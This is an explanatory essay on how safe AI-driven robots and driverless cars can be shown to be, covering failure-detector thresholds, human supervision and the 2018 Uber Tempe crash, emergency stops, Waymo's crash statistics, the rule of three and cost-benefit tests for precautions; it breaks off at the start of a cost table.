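Someone still has to decide how high a score is too high. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for this that needs only successful runs.

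Suppose a company records 99 successful runs. It ranks the highest scores from each run and uses the 95th from the bottom as its alarm threshold. If conditions stay the same, the highest score of a new successful run is equally likely to fall into any of 100 places: below all the others, between two neighbouring scores, or above them all. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

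In general, with n successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in place

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 20 runs and a 5% limit, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score, and one odd run can push it far too high. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports this problem in tests on real robots, where some detectors missed many failures because the threshold was set from 20 runs. With 18 runs, k is 19, which is more than the number of runs, so the rule gives no threshold.

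The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, which is a big assumption for a robot that moves into a new house, works after dark or receives an updated policy. Podolinsky and colleagues tested the rule in 14 simulations with false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%. When the robot faced new tasks, false alarms stayed within the limit in at most 3 of the 14. On familiar tasks, they did so in only 8 to 10. The limit holds on average across all the sets of runs a company might have recorded, so any one set can lead to more false alarms than the limit allows.

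The rule doesn't limit missed failures, because it is calculated only from successful runs. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it, raising false alarms in 5% of successful runs and catching 5% of failed ones. A company that advertises a "guaranteed" detector may therefore be promising only to limit false alarms.

To limit missed failures as well as false alarms, a company needs data from failed runs. Podolinsky and colleagues used between 92 and 120 failed runs each time they set a threshold. With false alarms limited to 20%, they could promise in half of the tests that the detector would catch at least 35% of failures by the time the mistake became apparent. On familiar tasks, it actually caught 58%. With false alarms limited to 10%, they couldn't make any such promise. A company can easily collect a hundred failures when the robot is handling toy mushrooms, but it can't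 let a robot drop patients to collect data, so for the worst accidents it would have to rely on dummies and simulators.

### How many failures, and how early

In tests on five tasks, three of them simulated, FIPER caught 91% of the failures, on average about 30% of the way through the time allowed. It also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. With a stricter threshold, which unlike the first carries a false-alarm guarantee, it caught 72% of the failures, on average nearly halfway through. Römer and colleagues had aimed for false alarms in 1% to 10% of successful runs, but the rate was 16%. This was probably because many test runs used objects or positions that were not in the runs used to set the threshold.

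Even these figures may overstate how well the detector works. In most such tests, a successful run ends when the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until time runs out, so a long run has probably failed. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the detector with a clock that had no sensors and sounded an alarm once a run had lasted longer than most successful ones. They scored both by averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that set off no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. On one, pushing a T-shaped block into place, it scored 97% to FIPER's 71%.

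When the scoring also rewarded early alarms, the clock did not beat FIPER on any task, which suggests that FIPER detects something besides the passing of time. But in a separate test of 1,248 runs, Li and colleagues found that camera images added very little to what the robot's own positions and movements already showed. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that these detectors give a useful early warning. An alarm that goes off because a task is taking too long is good enough for a robot stuck at a drawer, but it would come too late to stop a robot from punching someone.

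There is less evidence from real robot arms. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) had an arm put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Their best detector caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The alarm typically came two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm, which was roughly when the trouble began, since the operator usually took about two seconds to react. In a cup-stacking task, the detector caught every failure with the second cup. It missed every failure with the first cup because those attempts ended before the arm reached any situation the detector had learned about. The results of the team's main detectors on this arm could be due to chance, so the stove result is encouraging but weak.

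Two seconds is plenty of time for a program to detect trouble. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector needs about a tenth of a millisecond per reading, but it gets new information only when the policy plans again, which was every 0.4 seconds in their main simulated tests. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 20 cm in that time. Larger models used to diagnose the problem take longer, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that this delay may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent.

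Whether an alarm is early enough also depends on the remedy available. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that, in tests with two VLAs, the last moment at which a task could be saved varied substantially with the remedy. Some detectors did well on the usual measures, yet intervening at every alarm gave a worse result than ignoring them all.

A more basic problem is that these detectors learn to recognise failure from runs in which the robot didn't finish its job. On the real arm that Podolinsky and colleagues used, more than half of the failures were bad grasps. But when a VLA in Chen and colleagues' tests handed a dangerous object to a mannequin standing in for a baby, it was following its instruction exactly. The detectors aren't trained to score a run like that as a failure.

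### What reaches the supervisor

Many alarms will go to a person, perhaps one supervising a whole fleet from an office. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations, a threshold aimed at a 10% false-alarm rate caught 53% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 35% on new ones. Suppose one supervisor has 50 robots that each do 20 jobs a day, and 1 job in 100 goes wrong. At the 53% rate, the supervisor would get about 99 false alarms and 5 real ones a day, and about 5 more failures would come without a timely warning.

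A supervisor in that job would soon expect the next alarm to be false. Raising the alarm threshold would mean fewer interruptions but more missed failures. If pausing is harmless, it is better to have the robot pause by itself at every alarm, so that a slow answer from the supervisor only delays the work.

### A person watching: Tempe, 2018

The other arrangement is to have a person watch the machine continuously, ready to take over. Uber did this with the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

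| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds before | The operator looks down at her phone |
| 5.6 seconds before | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software registers an imminent collision and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, the car starts to slow and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 seconds before | The operator begins to steer, at 39 miles an hour |
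| Less than 1 second after | The operator brakes |

At about 43 miles an hour, the car travelled a little over 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop. The pedestrian was harder for a person to see in the dark than for the car's radar to detect. Even so, The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports that police called the crash "entirely avoidable". The car was about three and a half metres from her when the alert sounded.

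Uber had added the one-second delay so that the software's false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. It had also switched off emergency braking while the computer was driving. According to the NTSB, quoted by the Californian broadcaster KQED, this was to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". These choices left emergencies to a person who had nothing to do the rest of the time.

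Uber's operator had been streaming a television show and spent 34% of her time in the vehicle glancing at her phone, SiliconANGLE (2019) reports from the investigation. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had cameras pointed at its operators. But it couldn't show investigators any record that it had checked for phone use, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

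The psychologist Marc Green thinks the lapse was bound to happen. He points out in *Death By Uber 4* that the vehicle had completed the same test route 72 times without incident. People are poor at watching for something that almost never occurs, and they get worse as the machine improves. An operator who had to grab the wheel every ten minutes would have had a reason to keep looking at the road.

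Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the 2021 crash of an Indonesian airliner, Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle malfunctioned. It also cites a 2016 experiment in which everyone in a simulated fire followed a guide robot instead of a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

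Reminders to pay attention only partly work. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. In about 12,000 miles with the Autopilot system on, they set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. The warnings got them to touch the wheel again, but drivers also learned how long they could look away before the next one. A parent who has left a robot with the children won't get even these warnings, and no camera will check where the parent is looking.

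### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

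Htin uses the case to argue that a duty to oversee a machine can turn the overseer into a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for design defects. A related term is the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. In a crash with an automated system, the person nearest the controls takes the blame, which protects the company behind the system. Htin objects that laws requiring human oversight often demand something people can't reliably do, so anyone who accepts the job is likely to breach that duty.

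This argument is persuasive about the operator's boredom, but less persuasive about her streaming a television show. She broke a rule she knew about, and many people in her seat would have been bored without streaming anything. Green objects to naming her as the probable cause, which seems to go too far. She can have been at fault even if Uber's precaution was also bad. Someone deciding whether to rely on human supervision needs to know how often an ordinary supervisor will be looking at the right moment, and a rule about who is liable afterwards does little to change that.

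Htin would keep the overseer but require companies to design the job properly, with active tasks that keep people involved, displays that show when a model is outside the conditions it trained on, and training that covers failures as well as normal operation. A robot company could go further and stage harmless faults during ordinary shifts, then measure how many its supervisors catch and how quickly. If they catch 6 out of 10 within five seconds, both the company and a court know roughly how well its supervision works. Uber's changes after the crash included a second operator in the car, better training and working automatic brakes, according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. The brakes probably matter most, since they still work when both operators are looking elsewhere.

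### Stopping a machine that has to balance

If someone notices trouble in time, they can press the red emergency stop button. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, the button can either cut the power at once while mechanical brakes lock the joints, or bring the arm to a controlled halt and then cut the power. Either way, the arm stops and needs no software to stay still.

Ding and colleagues pointed out that a walking humanoid falls if the stop button cuts its power. If it fell like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, the top of its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than twenty times the speed limit worked out earlier for an arm touching someone's chest. A robot with limp joints would crumple and land more slowly, but it could still fall on anyone within about its own height. The robot could instead stand still with the power on, but that prevents a fall only if its balancing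 software works, and nobody can yet certify that it does.

In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. The hardest part is defining a safe stop for a machine that can fall over when its power is cut. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it would not answer that question for a humanoid in a home.

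One practical answer is to lower the robot before cutting the power. Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoids work in warehouses, introduced Digit 5 in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot moves out of the way, stands still or kneels when its sensors detect a person nearby. The company's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A kneeling robot has a much shorter distance to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, someone can then switch it off.

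But kneeling takes time, and the robot has to keep its balance on the way down. If it needs two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres. The robot could also reach 1.7 metres if it fell, so it has to start kneeling when the person is about 5 metres away. That is feasible in a warehouse aisle. Agility's promotional video shows the robot kneeling as someone comes round a corner, but at a corner, as in most kitchens, the robot may first see a person only 2 metres away. It also relies on what Agility calls "proprietary AI algorithms" to detect people, so it may share the weakness of camera-based safety filters.

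### When the safe state does the harm

A robot that has stopped can still injure someone if it starts moving again. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

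Pulling over was the planned safe state, and it is the right response to most minor collisions, since a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the software had classified the collision as a side impact and did not register that a person was under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the accident for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The car began to pull over almost at once, so no one had a chance to intervene.

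In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a collision of this kind. But staying put isn't always safe, and San Francisco's fire department had complained that year about stopped driverless cars blocking its engines. The best response depends on facts about the scene, and a robot that has just had an accident may well have those facts wrong. A reasonable default is for the robot to stay still and call a person after any contact with something it can't identify, which may hold up traffic but prevents a car from dragging anyone.

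Household robots will have the same trouble on a smaller scale. If a robot freezes while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps coming. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that factories plan an approved way out of each action, then test the plan by withdrawing the robot's permission to continue at random points during the action and comparing its response with the plan. The test suits unexplainable robots well because engineers only need to know what the robot was holding and doing when they interrupted it. For the kettle, they could run the test thousands of times with cold water and a dummy.

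### Which tasks leave enough time

A few rough examples show how much the usefulness of a stop varies. The times are illustrative and assume that an attentive person takes about a second and a half to react.

| Trouble | Time before harm | What a stop can do |
|---|---|---|
| An arm swings at someone half a metre away, at 1 metre per second | 0.5 seconds | A person is too late, and a detector probably is too |
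| A robot carries a hot pan towards a toddler 4 metres away, at half a metre per second | 8 seconds | An adult who is watching can prevent the injury |
| A robot begins to lift a patient with the sling badly fastened | Several seconds | It helps before the patient's weight is off the bed; afterwards the robot must lower the patient |
| A robot leaves medicine beside a baby | Perhaps minutes | Nothing, unless someone also takes the medicine away |

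A detector that gets new information every 0.4 seconds and a brake that takes another 0.3 seconds may need 0.7 seconds to stop the swinging arm, which is already too long. Only a limit set beforehand, such as a weak motor or a low speed, offers much protection. Supervision is more useful for slow tasks where a person can recognise early signs of trouble, and most useful where the robot can pause at any point without making things worse.

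Designers can also add a pause where a task would otherwise leave no time to step in. A robot could stop just before a step that it can't undo, such as taking a patient's weight or tipping a kettle, and wait for someone to approve it. That person can take as long as they need and doesn't have to watch the robot between approvals. But people who approve the same step two hundred times will probably stop checking it, so the robot should wait for approval only before the few steps that could seriously hurt someone.

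## How much can testing show?

Nobody can supervise or approve every movement a robot makes, so people also have to rely on its past behaviour. On one view, a good enough record makes an explanation unnecessary. If a robot has done a job a million times and hurt almost nobody, its users may not need to know how it chose each movement.

Medicine supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies moods. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred the most extensive operation for breast cancer because their theory implied that removing more tissue would make the disease less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Likewise, a buyer who insists on a convincing explanation of a robot's behaviour could end up with a robot that injures more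 people.

The medical argument applies only to uses that someone has tested. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The rating was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could go home, some asthma patients might have died as a result.

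An American legal proposal from 2017 applies similar reasoning to driverless cars. One operating system in effect drives a whole fleet, so a court would judge it by the fleet's overall performance rather than by the particular crash. A manufacturer would meet its duty of reasonably safe design if pre-sale testing showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk by telling them what a year's insurance should cost. It would still be liable for crashes caused by faulty hardware or programming errors.

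This would remove much of the difficulty that Rachum-Twaig sees in proving breach, since a jury can compare two crash rates, once someone has measured them, without understanding the network. The jury might still have to decide whether an unexplained crash came from a programming error or from the risk that remains in a working system.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same unknown chance p of hurting someone on every job, and the jobs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that it completes n jobs without hurting anyone is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could plausibly be after a clean run, a tester looks for the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

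(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 jobs without an injury, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the robot hurts someone on fewer than 1 job in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a robot with a higher injury rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 jobs without an injury, not that there is a 95% chance that this robot is that safe.

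Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used this kind of calculation to work out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate.

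Safe cars could easily fail the test for deaths. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have a 22% chance of avoiding any. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. A company would need about 550 million miles without a death to prove that its cars caused half as many deaths as human drivers.

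Small improvements are even harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock found that if a company's cars had a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, the company would have to drive them 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish, before driverless cars went on sale, how often they would kill people.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

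The self-driving car company Waymo has the largest published record of driverless travel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault.

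On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The reduction varied widely by type of crash.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93% |
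| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist hit | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's figures imply that its cars had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because 3 is such a small count, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, Waymo's cars had about 183 where human drivers would have had 1,024, and the interval is narrower, from roughly 79% to 85%. Both calculations treat the human crash rate as exactly known, although it isn't. The count of 3 could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

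Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report very minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported. This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

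The study included too few crashes to show much about some types. Only three involved cyclists, so the interval for those crashes ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's own larger record now shows a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists. The study was also not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions that the companies wrote.

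Human drivers' crash rate is hard to estimate. In San Francisco, Waymo puts their injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Waymo's estimate gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injuries that people never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area without either adjustment. Even against their lower human rate, Waymo's injury crashes in San Francisco were about 76% less frequent.

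Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that the human average includes drunk and inexperienced drivers and cars more than 20 years old, while robotaxis are new and full of safety features. The age of the cars doesn't seem to explain much of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on the same site, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models. Comparing them with sober, attentive drivers is much harder because nobody knows how many miles those people drive.

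Waymo's cars also had fewer people in them who could be hurt. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Empty cars can't be the whole explanation, since crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82% in Waymo's figures, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

### What the record leaves open about deaths

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumed no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot, fell in front of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The human death rate includes deaths in crashes that someone else caused, so a fair count has to include this one. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles, above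 the 1.09 for human drivers.

That human rate also covers freeways, country roads, trucks and motorcycles, so it isn't the right benchmark for taxis on city streets. Waymo accepts that its cars haven't driven far enough to compare deaths reliably, and doesn't report them separately.

The 50 million miles in the institute's study included no deaths, but this is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

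Serious injuries have fallen, so deaths have probably fallen too, because most of the ways a car can kill someone can also injure them seriously. But a company can't prove this by counting injuries, because a rare fault might kill people without causing many lesser injuries first.

### Home robots have hardly any record

No humanoid maker appears to publish a comparable record of hours worked near people and injuries caused. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit estimates humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems needed to collect and learn from failures. iMerit works in that business, so the estimate isn't neutral. But as Koetsier writes, a polished demonstration shows nothing about rare and messy situations.

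Figure's 420 household trials of Helix 2.5 are too few to show that the robot rarely injures people. Even if nobody was hurt in any of them, the injury rate could be as high as about 1 in 140 trials, by the rule of three (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a family that gave the robot ten jobs a day would have about one injury every two weeks on average.

The true limit may be weaker still, because the trials took place in only 30 homes. If the danger comes from something about the home, such as a low glass table or a dog that chases the robot, repeating trials in the same home adds little evidence. In the worst case, the company effectively has 30 independent trials instead of 420, and the rule gives a limit of about 1 home in 10.

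Home robots also lack a good comparison group. Police forces and insurers have counted car crashes for decades, but nobody records how many people get hurt per load of laundry. Without such figures, a company that knew its robot's exact injury rate still couldn't tell whether families were safer with it.

### New places and new software

A test record supports a prediction only if the future resembles the tests. Waymo's comparison covered ordinary streets, and the company had driven relatively little on freeways. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reported that California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways in November 2026, after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The next day, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reported that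 the company had stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo's city record was still good evidence about city streets, but it couldn't show how the cars would handle freeway roadworks.

Software updates raise a similar problem, even if the robot never goes anywhere new. Unlike aspirin, which stays the same after its trial, a learned policy may change every month. Waymo's cars drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. If its engineers restarted the count after each monthly update, they could collect useful evidence about injuries but would never come close to 275 million miles.

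Waymo instead combines the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too little data for each. It tests every new version separately before release. Combining versions is reasonable for judging what the service has done so far. Using the combined miles to predict future performance requires assuming that the latest version is no worse than the earlier ones, which can't be shown from miles the earlier versions drove.

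Some evidence remains valid after a software update. Impact tests, for example, still apply if the update can't raise the limits on speed and force, because new software doesn't make an arm heavier or its motor stronger. To test the policy, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and look for commands that differ. They can use these differences to decide where to test next, even if they can't explain them. They should also test whether a fix works. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that some mistakes continued after a software fix.

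Robots that keep learning after sale are harder to test, because each one gradually changes in its own way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a study of certification by experts from the aircraft, rail and car industries, covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. A company could still follow thousands of its learning robots for a year and measure how often they go wrong. A buyer would then know the average risk of owning one, but not the risk from a particular robot that has spent the year copying a careless person.

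### When the whole fleet fails together

The rule of three treats every mile as a separate trial, which is badly wrong for a fault that affects all the cars at once. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. Understanding AI reports that at the beginning of April, Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and that several crashes appear to have followed.

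Adding more cars adds up test miles faster but provides little extra evidence about a fault that an update introduces across the whole fleet. For such faults, each update counts as one trial. If a fleet has received 50 updates without a shared failure, we can conclude only that the chance of one per update is below about 6%, even if its cars have driven a billion miles. Releasing each update to a few hundred robots first, as an insurer might require, can reveal a shared fault before it reaches the rest.

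### Staging the dangerous moment

Testers can stage rare situations instead of waiting for them to happen. Suppose a child runs into a home robot's path once in 10,000 jobs. A tester could send a child-sized dummy across its path 3,000 times. If the robot never hits the dummy, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000 of these encounters, which is 1 in 10 million jobs. Showing the same thing in ordinary use would take 30 million jobs in which the robot never hit a child.

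The saving assumes that children run in front of the robot about once in 10,000 jobs, and that the dummy moves and looks enough like a child. If children do it ten times as often, the limit is ten times weaker. The test also covers only this danger, not others such as hot water or medicine.

Simulation makes it practical to run millions of such tests. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with their software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the road record can't yet provide. But the tests covered only crashes that had happened to human drivers, so they included none of the new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

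A simulator can also be wrong about the world. If simulated floors are never wet, a million runs without a failure are no evidence of how the robot will behave on a freshly mopped kitchen floor. Engineers can check the simulator by staging a few hundred of the same situations with a real robot and comparing the results. If the results match closely, the other simulated runs are more believable, at least for situations similar to those checked.

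Testers can also search for failures by changing the lighting, the objects and the instructions until the robot does something harmful. Chang and colleagues found in this way that a model would put medicine down beside a baby, which an ordinary household might not discover for years. One such failure proves that the harm is possible, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because the tester may have looked in the wrong places. The share of tests that end badly doesn't show how often accidents would happen in ordinary use, because the tester chose difficult cases on purpose.

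Kalra and Paddock recommended using simulation, staged scenarios and small pilot services alongside road tests. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then, and wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence came in.

### Harms that disappear in the average

Suppose a care home's lifting robots cut fall injuries from 100 a year to 20, but also injure 5 patients a year by trapping them against the bed rail, which the nurses never did. Total injuries fall by 75%, so the home is right to prefer the robots. But anyone who looks only at the total will miss 5 injuries that a cheap change to the rail might prevent.

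Waymo's record contains something similar. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have been at fault, it had nearly always been too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked and ran over his foot. It stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes, while most human drivers would have moved off it within seconds.

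Another case shows that a measure can miss a harm completely. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't cleared to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this one, where nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count an untouched human-driven car as part of a crash either. This rule makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves out one of the main ways a very cautious car can hurt people.

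Household records could have the same gap. A company that counts blows, burns and falls would have no category for a security robot locking a family member in. The company needs a place for complaints that fit no category, and someone to read them.

### A record for one use

A good average is enough for some decisions. A city choosing between human-driven taxis and Waymo's on streets where both already drive has strong evidence that fewer people will be injured in Waymo's. It has much less evidence about driving in snow, because hardly any snow falls in the cities where the data were collected.

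For a humanoid that tidies homes with small children, the company would first need to list the robot's tasks and the highest injury rate people would accept. If that limit were one serious injury in 10,000 years of use, the company would need about 30,000 years of use without a serious injury to show that the robot met it. 10,000 robots could provide that in three years, but the company couldn't collect the evidence before the first sale. It would have to start with safer tasks, such as folding laundry with a weak arm, and add riskier ones as the record grew.

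The robots would have to work in thousands of different homes. The company would record the hours they spent near people, the software version and every injury, including those where the robot touched nobody, and compare the results with similar homes that had no robot. It would also run staged tests with dummies to cover dangers too rare to appear in three years, and repeat those tests after each update.

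Someone outside the company should be able to check the figures. This is difficult even for driverless cars in the United States, where companies must report crashes but not miles driven. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system can't continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. For home robots, regulators could require companies to report both injuries and hours of use from the first sale, because missing years of data would be hard to reconstruct once many robots are in use.

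## How to value a precaution when the chance of harm is unknown

A precaution seldom removes all the danger, so the legal scholar Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, reads P in the Hand formula as the difference that one precaution makes to the chance of injury. A court then compares the robot with the measure and the same robot without it. The robot is in use in both cases, so the court doesn't have to decide whether anyone should use it. If P instead meant the chance that the robot will ever hurt someone, the formula would seem to lead to the yes-or-no choice about the whole activity that Rachum-Twaig wants to avoid.

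*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) illustrates this with a railway whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that does $200,000 of damage. Spark-catching devices would cost $35,000 a year and cut the chance to 30%. They would prevent an average of $40,000 of damage a year, so the railway is negligent if it goes without them. Electrifying the line would prevent all the fires, but it would cost $200,000 a year to avoid an average of $100,000 in damage, so the railway doesn't have to do it. These calculations only compare precautions, so they don't determine whether there should be a railway at all.

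### The break-even chance

Suppose a community centre has a robot that tidies the halls and helps in the kitchen. A scanner that stops the arm when someone comes close would cost $2,000 a year and prevent 80% of injuries, and each injury costs $200,000. If p is the yearly chance of an injury without the scanner, the scanner is worth its cost when

2,000 < 0.8 × p × 200,000

which means when p is above 1.25%.

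The centre still doesn't know p, but now it only needs to know whether p is above 1.25%. For any measure, the break-even chance is B/(eL), where e is the share of injuries the measure prevents. B, L and e are easier to find than p. The supplier quotes B, past injuries give an idea of L, and testers can estimate e by moving dummies towards the arm, without learning why the arm moves. If the scanner prevented only 40% of injuries, the break-even chance would double to 2.5%.

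After 100 robot-years without an injury, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on p at about 3%. The true chance could still be above or below 1.25%, so it is unclear whether the scanner is justified. The limit falls to 1.25% after 240 injury-free robot-years and to about 0.6% after 500. At 0.6%, the scanner would prevent at most $960 of harm a year, which doesn't justify it on cost alone. Injuries could settle the question sooner, because four in 100 robot-years would show with the same confidence that p is above 1.25%.

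These must be years without a scanner. If the 500 injury-free years came from robots that had one, the chance of injury without it could be five times as high, or 3%, and whether to keep the scanner would still be undecided. The centre shouldn't remove the scanner because of a good record that the scanner may have produced. It could instead have the scanner record every stop, and have staff check how many stops kept a robot from hitting someone. The centre would then learn about p from near misses instead of injuries.

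Htin argues that the burden B is undefined for opaque AI, because the burden of having doctors check a diagnosis they have no means of checking "effectively approaches infinity". This is a fair objection to requiring that check, but it doesn't apply to a precaution with a definite price, such as a scanner, and it doesn't excuse a company from taking cheap measures.

### A menu of measures

The centre has options besides the scanner. Suppose the robot is worth $15,000 a year to the centre after expenses. In the table below, each arrangement from the scanner to the fence also includes the measures listed above it, and the costs include any loss of the robot's usefulness. The figures are invented.

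| Arrangement | Total cost a year | Injuries prevented | Yearly chance of injury, as sold, above which this step pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | $0 | 0% | – |
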